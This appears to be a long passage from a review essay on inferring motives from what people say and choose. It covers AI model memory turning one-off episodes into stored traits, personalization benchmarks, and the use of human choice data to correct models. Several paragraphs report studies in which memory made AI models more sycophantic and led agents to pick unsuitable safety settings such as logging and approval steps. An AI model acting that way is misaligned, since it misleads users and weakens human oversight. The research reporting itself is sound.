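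The two are often impossible to tell apart from text, because both lead people to write the same sentence. In the example, the man's statement is three times as likely under B as under A. Repetition adds little evidence, since a man with a convenient excuse will use it every time. A reader who treated five repetitions as independent evidence would put the probability of A at 0.4% instead of 17%. A vivid or emotional explanation isn't much better evidence, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed.

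An unflattering statement, such as "I'm free on Sundays, but I can't be bothered to cook", is more informative because it is easier to believe. The audience also matters, because the man has more reason to make excuses to his doctor than to the person delivering his food. But a model given only one sentence from a forum or chat may have no information about who the audience was or what they had just asked.

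People can also sincerely want something and give a false excuse for not acting on it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute to react to eight social media posts. Participants then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The final sample consisted of 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving it at most one coin. As a group, they gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them any more than with low-quality ones.

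These participants blamed the gap on algorithms and on companies that profit from controversy. That is a reasonable complaint about real feeds, but it can't explain their behavior in the experiment, where the researchers chose the posts and no algorithm responded to clicks. The one-minute timer and the instruction to react instinctively are better explanations. The participants may have wanted better news and been wrong about why they didn't choose it.

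The same could be true of the man who orders takeaway. Under explanation C, he would rather cook, as he says, but working late isn't what stops him. A model that accepted or rejected his whole statement would get half of it wrong, so it has to judge the wish and the explanation separately. It may also have to revise its judgment, because on Cushman's account of rationalization, a man who keeps saying he would rather cook may eventually mean it.

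## Do assistants with memory turn single episodes into traits?

If an assistant without memory misreads the man who orders takeaway, the mistake lasts only until the conversation ends. An assistant with memory carries a stored description of the user, called a user profile, from one conversation to the next, so a single misreading could affect hundreds of later answers. Models often make claims about users that go beyond what users have told them, and they often bring up true facts where they don't belong. Researchers have measured the misuse of true facts much more thoroughly than the storing of false ones.

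### How a guest's dinner becomes a diet

Suppose Priya tells an assistant that her vegan cousin is visiting on Friday and asks it to order a vegan curry. The table shows how a memory system could lose the information about the cousin.

| Step | Result | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a statement | "Priya ordered a vegan curry on Friday" | The cousin |
| Summarise | "Priya eats vegan food" | The fact that it happened once |
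| Store | "Diet: vegan" | The conversation that would reveal the mistake |
| Retrieve | Priya asks what to cook for her birthday, and the entry comes up | A check that the entry applies |
| Insert in the prompt | The prompt states that Priya is vegan | Any sign that this was a guess |

Some systems discard episodes by design. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told models to keep "only the resulting persona profile rather than a raw log of activity". The models dropped or reworded about 14% of the profile's lines at each update. Most facts survived in some form, but that doesn't show whether the circumstances behind them did too. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) cites research by Bensal and colleagues in which compressing memories preserved users' misconceptions and discarded the context that would have clarified them.

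*PACIFIC* goes further and recommends personality traits for compressing a user's history, much as a friend can predict what you need without remembering every event. In its experiments, giving a model 25 of a person's preferences instead of 5 lowered its accuracy from 61.75% to 59.5%. That is a reason to select memories carefully, but it doesn't show that traits should replace them.

Retrieval usually depends on similarity of meaning. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the system converts the user's question and each stored entry into lists of numbers, q and v, and calculates

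similarity = q · v / (‖q‖ ‖v‖).

It then puts the highest-scoring entries into the prompt. "Diet: vegan" should score fairly high for a question about a birthday dinner, because both concern food. The cousin can't affect the score, because the entry no longer mentions her.

### One occasion and many

Personality psychologists argued for years about how much a single act reveals. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed the research and found that correlations between people's behaviour in different situations seldom exceeded about 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that averages over many days are far more consistent than single acts. William Fleeson later had people report their behaviour several times a day. A typical person showed nearly the full range of a trait within a few weeks, but their average changed little from one week to the next.

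A standard formula reconciles these findings. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r, the averages of two separate sets of k occasions correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this is 0.83, so 20 meals are good evidence of how someone eats on average. But an assistant usually has to predict one meal. The average of 20 past occasions correlates with the next one at only

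r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r) ≈ 0.41,

and even an unlimited record couldn't raise this above √0.2, or about 0.45. An accurate trait is therefore still a weak guide to what Priya wants tonight unless the assistant also knows something about tonight.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that people often behave consistently within one kind of situation but differently in another. The memory entry "Orders vegan food when her cousin visits" records this kind of pattern, so it would be better than "Diet: vegan".

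### Traits that nobody mentioned

Sun and colleagues come closest to measuring false traits. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually a job and a hobby or two. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the three facts supported each claim in the answers, and agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample.

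Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims went beyond the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate (35.1%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (35.4%). The rate was 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.7% for the small Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the unsupported claims were made up, and the rest were stereotypes, such as the claim that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment.

These figures probably overstate the risk to a stored profile. Describing a stranger's home requires making things up, and 58% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% for presents. When the researchers instead asked for a list of inferences with the evidence for each, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of them. So models can usually work out what the facts support, but often go beyond it when the task rewards detail. An unsupported claim may also be true.

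A small pilot with two invented people and eight rounds of conversation tested what models store. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. It kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time. Some growth was inevitable because the instructions required models to retain earlier attributes. Still, Sun and colleagues found no case in which any of the 12 models withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it.

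None of this tests Priya's case, in which the user states the reason for what she did, and there seems to be no published test of it. Researchers could write three versions of her conversation. In one she says she is ordering for her cousin, in another she gives no reason, and in the third she says she is vegan. In all three, she later asks what to cook for herself.

Suppose the assistant treats her as vegan in 30 of 100 runs of the cousin version. Researchers could repeat all 100 runs with the original conversation in the prompt instead of the stored entry. If the number falls to 5, the memory system is responsible for most of the failures. If it stays near 30, the model is inferring too much from the order even when the prompt mentions the cousin, which would be correspondence bias rather than a storage fault.

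### True preferences in the wrong place

Most benchmarks start from a correct profile and test whether the assistant avoids using it when it shouldn't. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,700 questions for *OP-Bench*, based on the conversation histories of 20 people. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with four memory systems and with no memory system.

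Some questions had nothing to do with the user, such as asking someone who likes cooking how HTTP differs from HTTPS. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. The score without memory was bound to be high, since the model had no memories to misuse. The results on flattery are more revealing. When a question contained a factual mistake related to the user's interests, memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the mistake from 81 to between 38 and 44.

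Hu and colleagues also measured repetition by comparing a model's answers to different questions about the same interest. GPT-4o-mini's score for variety fell from 72 to between 54 and 63. This measure is harder to interpret because good advice for one person should overlap somewhat across questions.

To learn why memory has these effects, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its prompt. The models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. The memory systems also returned many entries even when no relevant ones existed. High attention doesn't prove that a memory changed the answer, but both results fit the idea that models treat anything in the profile as something to use.

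People are much better than models at ignoring irrelevant preferences. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), people and models decided whether a stored preference should play no part in an answer, support it or dominate it. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help them sleep. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when each question came with one preference.

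| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 38 |

When judging several preferences at once, people got every decision right 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results don't show this clearly, because the smallest model did worst when there was only one preference to judge.

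Stored beliefs and habits can also affect how honest or careful an assistant is. Zhang and colleagues tested six models with four memory systems. Without memory, 19.3% of the models' answers were sycophantic, meaning they agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy. With memory, the average was between 39.8% and 45.1%, depending on the system. (The paper gives the range as 37.5% to 44.9%, which doesn't match its figures for individual models.) The model mattered more than the memory system. GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 2.5% to about 8%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

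The researchers also gave agents memories of everyday traits, such as impatience, and then a professional task with safety settings like logging and approval steps. In the detailed results, the agents chose unsuitable settings in about 39% of cases without memory and 61% to 76% with it, but the paper's introduction gives 5.1% for agents without memory, so the size of the increase is uncertain. An increase is still worrying, because someone who is impatient in queues may be very patient about backups, and a correct observation about them can do harm if the assistant applies it everywhere.

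More recent models show more restraint, though not consistently. Jiang and colleagues built 200 simulated users from over a million anonymised social media interactions. Claude Opus 4.8 left personal details out of general answers 87% of the time and avoided mentioning a sensitive event, such as a divorce or an illness, 73% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided mentioning sensitive events only 38% of the time when given the user's whole history, but about 60% of the time when given a short profile. Giving GPT-5.5 a short profile instead of the whole history made little difference on sensitive events and slightly reduced restraint overall.

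How a model writes the profile also seems to matter. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini showed more restraint with profiles written by GPT-5.5 than with profiles written by Gemini.

### Entries that have expired

A stored preference can also become outdated before the assistant uses it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should then stop assuming that they cycle, even though they never said they had stopped.

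The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly 55.2% of the time. When the new message concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives, the model recognised 92% of outdated facts if asked about them directly. Its success rate fell to 30% when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. When the new message made the old fact outdated only indirectly, as the broken leg does, the rates were 69% and 14%.

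Some of the expected answers are themselves hasty conclusions. In another example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a scorpion indoors and into their boot. Chao and colleagues count this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An assistant that gives the expected answer has turned one episode into a lasting fact, so a high score on this kind of scenario isn't entirely reassuring.

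Memory systems often fail to act on new information even when they have it. Given new evidence, one system retrieved the relevant old entry 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem with short-term interests, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 relied on an expired interest in 26% of cases when it used a written profile, and in 51% when it used Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves short facts by similarity, even though those facts were dated.

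### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to preserve circumstances is to keep the whole record, but the model then has to read much more text. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 read about 417,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question with the full history and 5,300 with a written profile. It scored 53.4% overall with the history and 49.4% with the profile. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the profile (51.5%) than with the history (47.7%), so more context doesn't always help.

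An assistant could use fewer resources by keeping a short entry with the reason, the date and a link to the original conversation. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend labeling each entry as stated by the user, inferred from evidence or unsupported, but they didn't test whether this improves answers.

Chao and colleagues tested a system that revises old entries as new evidence arrives. It marks each affected entry as current, outdated or uncertain, and checks entries on other topics that might also have changed. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The system scored much lower on ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, at 32% and 43% for the two kinds of conflict. Every scenario contained an outdated memory, so a system would not have lost points for discarding entries that were still true.

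Requiring repeated evidence would stop many single episodes from becoming traits. Suppose that 5% of users are vegan, that vegans always order vegan meals and that other users do so one time in ten. After one vegan order with no explanation, the probability that the user is vegan is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%.

After three independent orders it is about 98%. But if Priya places all three while her cousin is staying for a week, they have the same cause and are little better evidence than one. The assistant can also create its own evidence if it recommends only vegan recipes and Priya cooks one, which adds another vegan meal to the record. A good rule would therefore count separate circumstances rather than individual orders.

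An assistant that waits for repeated evidence learns slowly. To create realistic users, Jiang and colleagues accepted a long-term preference only if explicit actions such as likes and saves, counted at one point each, added up to at least 20. They didn't test this threshold as a remedy, and it would be far too strict for someone who orders food once a week. Requiring repetition makes sense for traits the assistant infers, but it would be dangerous for facts the user states, since a user should have to mention a nut allergy only once.

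Users can correct the entries in a written profile themselves, but none of these studies measured how many mistakes they find. Few people would want to check a list of 125 attributes, and some might change an accurate entry to a flattering one, for example from "rarely cooks" to "loves cooking".

Checking or condensing memories before the model answers can reduce the misuse of true preferences. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of doing this. The largest improvements on their benchmark, up to 20%, often came with a drop in the assistant's recall of useful facts, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved scores by no more than 6.7%.

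Feng and colleagues had a model consider what the user probably meant, using

P(intent | question, profile) ∝ P(question | intent, profile) × P(intent | profile).

Someone who wants energetic music is unlikely to ask for something to fall asleep to, so that request counts against using the preference for energetic music. In practice, the method ranks the possible intentions instead of calculating exact probabilities. On difficult cases from a commercial assistant, it raised the proportion of correct decisions about individual preferences from 55% to 83%. Reminding the model to check whether each preference was relevant instead lowered the proportion to 24%.

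Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small filter that adjusts the similarity score according to the question. With GPT-4o-mini and the personal agent OpenClaw, it reduced the use of memories from unrelated areas of life from 27.0% to 3.5%. The filter did not measurably reduce recall in this case, as the score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

None of these filters would help Priya, because her supposed diet is relevant to a question about dinner and even a perfect filter should let it through. Removing it would require changing how the system writes or revises entries.

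Training on users' judgments has a similar limitation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, written with and without their memories. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. People preferred the answers with memories when Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.2 wrote them, but not when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The researchers chose questions for which memory changed the answer a lot, so these figures don't apply to everyday use.

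On the same comparisons, an automated judge chose the answer with memories 67% of the time and people chose it 45% of the time. A developer who relied on that judge would train an assistant to use memories more than people want. The researchers used the human judgments to train a model that predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time. That is close to the 73.9% rate at which people with a strong preference chose the same side again three days later. The researchers haven't yet used this model to train an assistant.

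More headings and greater length counted most in an answer's favour, ahead of any feature related to memory. Participants could edit their profiles before the comparisons began, so they may already have removed false entries like "Diet: vegan". An assistant trained on their judgments could learn when to leave out a true fact, but it would have few examples of how to handle a false one.

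## Can data on actual choices correct a model's account of motives?

An assistant that has recorded that a user "prefers takeaway" could check this against the user's later choices. Those choices can correct a mistaken motive if the user's circumstances change, because different motives then predict different choices, but they can't distinguish between motives that predict the same choices. Researchers have mainly combined language models with human data by treating the model's guesses as a starting point, training the model on people's decisions, or using a small human sample to correct the model's average error.

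### Updating the model's guesses

Take the man who orders takeaway most nights and says he would rather cook but works late. A language model first proposes motives: he prefers takeaway (A), his shifts prevent him from cooking (B), or he gives in to temptation (C). It then gives each motive a prior weight, which is its probability before the model sees any further choices. Finally, a choice model turns each motive into a prediction. A common one is the logit formula,

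log(p / (1 − p)) = v − sL − t,

where p is the probability that he cooks and v is how much more he values cooking than takeaway. L is 1 after a late shift and 0 otherwise, s is how much a late shift puts him off, and t is the strength of the temptation to order.

On a free evening L is 0, so the shifts don't affect the total. If he prefers takeaway, v might be −1.4 and t 0, which gives a 20% chance of cooking. If only the shifts stop him, v might be 0.85 and t 0, which gives 70%. If he gives in to temptation, v might be 0.85, but subtracting a t of 2.25 lowers the total to −1.4 and the chance to 20%.

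Suppose his employer cancels ten late shifts and he cooks on seven of those evenings. That sequence has a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.0022 under B and 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.0000066 under A or C, so it is about 340 times as likely under B. The table shows what four of the earlier readers would conclude from this, and what they would conclude if he had cooked only twice.

| Reader | B, if he cooks 7 times | A, if he cooks twice | C, if he cooks twice |
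|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99.7% | 33% | 66% |
| Takes the statement at face value | 99.8% | 8% | 92% |
| Neglects the shifts | 98.3% | 33% | 67% |
| Assumes people do what they want | 99.9% | 74% | 25% |

If he cooks seven times, even the reader who had put B at 14% becomes almost certain of B. That reader was wrong about how much a late shift matters, but the error doesn't affect evenings without one. If he cooks only twice, the readers all reject B but disagree about A and C as much as before. More evenings wouldn't help, because A and C assign the same probability to his choice each evening, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. His choices on free evenings reveal v − t, but not v or t separately. This is a small case of the value–rationality underdetermination.

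The free evenings are good evidence partly because the employer chose them. If the man swapped shifts whenever he felt like cooking, his free evenings would exaggerate how often he wants to cook. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for inferring preferences usually assume people act almost optimally. That assumption is wrong for someone who is still learning, and the man may be new to cooking. A beginner who ruins three dinners may go back to takeaway for a month without wanting it any more than before.

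There is some evidence that updating probabilities after each step a person takes helps a model allow for circumstances. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated person walked away from a Chinese restaurant, saw that a Japanese one was closed, and went back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o gave this explanation a probability of 1.2% when it judged the preferences directly. The probability was 48.4% when GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each step was under each of 20 possible preferences and the researchers' method updated the probabilities after every step.

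With two other prompting methods, the model raised its probability that the person preferred Chinese food. It treated the final choice as the preference and did not account for the restaurant being closed, much as an observer with correspondence bias would. The main comparison started with equal weights on all 20 preferences, so it tested how the model updated the weights, not the model's own prior weights.

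Updating also can't add a motive that the model never proposed. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model suggest a small set of explanations and discard unlikely ones before the main calculation, which saves a lot of computation. But if an overly charitable model never suggests that the man wants to avoid his share of the cooking, no number of skipped dinners will raise the probability of that motive above zero.

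### How much are the first guesses worth?

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how useful a model's starting guesses were on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They asked Qwen3-32B to state trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. At 30 francs an hour, for example, a train that takes 20 minutes longer has to be 10 francs cheaper to be equally attractive. They converted these answers into weights in a logit model and updated the weights after each choice.

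Before any of the user's choices were observed, using the model's guesses improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no information. But surveying about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset, gave equally good probabilities. On three datasets, the guesses' advantage in accuracy disappeared after one observed choice from the user.

The model was also far too confident. On the Swiss data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the program learned as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. If an assistant misreads someone, the more certain it is of its first guess, the more of that person's choices it needs to see before it drops the guess.

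The guesses gave better probabilities than the uninformed starting point for American car buyers, but worse ones for Chinese buyers who answered the same survey. The model may contain more information about American buyers, although the Chinese buyers were also harder to predict from other people's choices.

### Training on people's decisions

Researchers can also train the language model itself on choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) and called the result Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict the choices but not the surrounding instructions.

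The table shows the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
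| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%, for the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama. The improvement carried over to tasks that were not in the training data.

But a model can predict choices well without a good account of why people make them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that people will repeat their last choice. The rule predicts most choices correctly but fails when someone changes their mind. Similarly, the prediction "he will order takeaway again" is right most nights whether A, B or C is true.

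One test of Centaur used a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one after 50 rounds. People usually switch within several rounds. When Centaur had to make every choice itself, instead of predicting the next choice in a person's record, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never did. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted less accurately but switched more like the simple learning model that supplied the comparison data.

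Binz and colleagues had run a similar check on another slot-machine game and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people did. But Namazova and colleagues found that in the same game, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. A simulated person can therefore reach a human-like score without responding to the situation as people do.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did, and Liu and Ding take this as evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt still included choices other than J, so a good model should predict that the person would keep ignoring the order. Stronger evidence is that Centaur still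 beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the sequence of key presses, which contains no information about what the person was trying to do.

According to Science (2025), other critics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it could learn almost any regular pattern, including one in which memories get stronger with time, because it contains no theory of how people think.

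This is a good reason not to infer motives directly from Centaur, but a model like it can still help researchers test an explanation. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes an example where people chose between two products that four experts had rated. DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this explanation did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert had rated it positively. A revised explanation, in which people weigh both considerations at once, fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

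The same approach could expose a bad account of someone's motives. A model trained on choices could find the evenings that the explanation "he works late" doesn't account for, and a language model could suggest what those evenings have in common. Centaur would be a poor choice for this, because its training data came mostly from learning and decision tasks and contained little about differences between individuals.

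### Training on thirty people

Few companies or researchers have 10 million relevant choices. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether a small pilot study is enough. They used data from an earlier experiment on 929 American adults. Participants played robbers who had to choose between two beaches or give up. A queen announced where she had put new security measures, but she might have been lying. Participants said where they thought the security was and then chose, and their bonus depended on the result.

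When GPT-4.1 played the participants, it gave only 19 different combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 from people. It almost always robbed the beach it had called most likely to be protected, while people did so 24.7% of the time. Training on data from about 30 participants produced at least 244 combinations and cut this gap between belief and action by more than half. Training on data from a quarter of the participants in every version of the experiment brought the rate of robbing that beach to about 24%, close to the human rate.

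The simulated participants still didn't make their choices for the same reasons as real people. In the human data, the researchers found 13 statistically significant relationships, such as the link between a belief and the decision to give up. The best trained model reproduced 10 of them with the right sign and added three false ones. One of the models trained on about 30 people reproduced none. So training can make simulated people contradict themselves about as often as real people do, without capturing what influences their choices.

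### Correcting the average with a small sample

Sometimes researchers need only an average, such as how many takeaway customers would cook if they had a free evening. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines predictions for many people with measurements of a few:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)].

Here f(X) is the model's prediction for a person with description X, and Y is what a person actually did. The first sum covers N people for whom there are only predictions. The second covers n people whose actions the researchers also observed, and gives the model's average error. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the logic to older survey methods that combined a human sample with a model's predictions.

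Suppose a model predicts that 60% of 10,000 customers would cook on a free evening. Researchers then observe 200 other customers, chosen at random, on such an evening. The model predicted 62% for this group, but only 45% cook. The average error is 45 − 62 = −17 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 17 = 43%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias.

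*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) briefly describes a later version, PPI++, which adjusts how much the predictions count by giving them a weight, λ. In the example, the estimate becomes 45 + λ(60 − 62). If λ is 0, the predictions have no effect and the estimate is 45%. If λ is 1, the estimate is 43% again.

Predictions sometimes only slightly reduce the number of people a study needs. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the reduction is roughly R², the share of variation the predictions explain. In the surveys about false claims, Choi and colleagues' simulated respondents matched real people's beliefs with correlations between 0.24 and 0.32, which gives an R² of 6% to 10%. A study that needed 1,000 people without the predictions would still need at least 900 with them. The formulas are also less reliable with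 fewer than 20 observed people.

Researchers can combine this correction with training, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines how to divide a small human sample between the two. Neither use of the sample provides a true record of motives. If Y is whether people cooked, the method corrects a prediction about cooking. If Y is the reason people gave, it makes the model's average match their stated reasons, including any excuses. Because the method corrects only the average, subtracting 17 points does not explain why one particular man ordered a curry.

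### Interviews improve predictions of attitudes, not choices

Researchers can give a model much more information about an individual. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger.

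The table compares Claude Opus 5.5's predictions with people's answers. The error in the games is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information | Attitude questions correct | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Interviews and surveys closed more than half of the gap in attitudes but didn't help with the games. Claude's simulated choices in the games correlated with people's at 0.56 when it had only demographics, and at 0.45 to 0.50 when it had surveys or interviews. People's choices were consistent enough to predict, with a correlation of 0.90 between their own choices two weeks apart. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28.

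The simulations succeeded with attitudes partly because the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the attitude questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. To explain the results on the games, Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act when money is at stake. The simulated people also stayed too close to the choices that earn the most, however much Claude knew about them.

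Training on choices didn't solve this either. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers and game choices, which reduced the error in the games to 0.24. But the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and its simulated people were too generous instead of too selfish.

Other teams have built "digital twins", simulations of specific people based on their past answers. Toubia, Gui and Peng (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans for *Twin-2K-500*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these answers were correct about 72% of the time, or 88% as often as people were consistent with themselves. Most twin benchmarks measure this kind of accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats as a separate question whether the personal information is strong and stable enough for twins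 to replace some human measurements.

A twin can also predict someone's answers without anyone knowing why. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found that twins of chief financial officers predicted the officers' survey responses. The twins did best when they had an officer's earlier answers, and did poorly with officers who were new to the survey. The researchers say they can't tell whether the twins reproduce how the officers think.

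### What choice records leave out

A record of choices usually leaves out the options people turned down. One of the datasets in *Agentic-Priors* comes from Londoners' travel diaries. A diary might show that someone took the bus, but that is hard to interpret without knowing whether a train was available and what it cost. Other researchers had to reconstruct the routes, times and prices of the alternatives. Similarly, a delivery app records the man's dinner orders but not the evenings he cooked, or the cooking class he would have joined if his town had one.

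Even a complete record of an outcome may not explain it. For Chen's sales conversations, payment records show which parents never bought, but they don't show whether a parent who wrote "Busy" really had no time.

Filling these gaps reduces the man's privacy. To learn what he does on free evenings, an assistant needs his work schedule and some record of what he eats, which may also reveal when his flatmate is home. But it may not need much of either. Each free evening on which he cooks multiplies the odds of B by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so three in a row raise the probability of B from 14% to about 88%. Years of late evenings would add nothing if takeaway is equally likely on them under all three motives. An assistant could therefore ask about a few informative evenings without collecting the rest of his history.

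Personal details are also sometimes less useful than they seem. On most datasets in *Agentic-Priors*, the model's guesses were about as useful without information such as the user's age and income. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy in predicting attitudes fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### Evidence about temptation

To separate preference from temptation, an assistant needs a choice that people with each motive would make differently. Commitments that people make against their own temptations are a good example. Suppose the man cooks on only two of ten free evenings, so the careful reader gives A 33% and C 66%. The assistant then offers to block the takeaway app on his free evenings. Suppose 40% of people who give in to temptation would accept, but only 5% of people who simply prefer takeaway.

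If he accepts, the ratio of C to A rises from 2 to 2 × 0.40/0.05 = 16, and temptation becomes about 94% likely. If he refuses, the ratio falls only to 2 × 0.60/0.95 ≈ 1.3, and temptation is still 56% likely. A refusal is weak evidence because many people who regret their takeaways wouldn't want an assistant to lock them out. An acceptance would also lead the reader who assumed that people do what they want, and had put A at 74%, to favor temptation, at about 73%.

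The timing of his choices could also help. If he picks ingredients on Sunday for Wednesday's dinner but orders takeaway on Wednesday, he may have given in to temptation, or he may have had an unexpectedly tiring day. Several such reversals on ordinary Wednesdays would point to temptation. Still, buying ingredients lets him feel like someone who cooks without much effort or expense, so a commitment is better evidence if it requires some sacrifice and he keeps it when he could easily cancel.

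The underdetermination theorem still applies here, because blocking an app is also behaviour. The inference depends on assuming that people restrict their future choices to protect what they value. A language model could supply that assumption, which is usually sensible but can be wrong in a particular case. The man might block the app only because his sister keeps criticising what he eats, and still prefer takeaway throughout the block.
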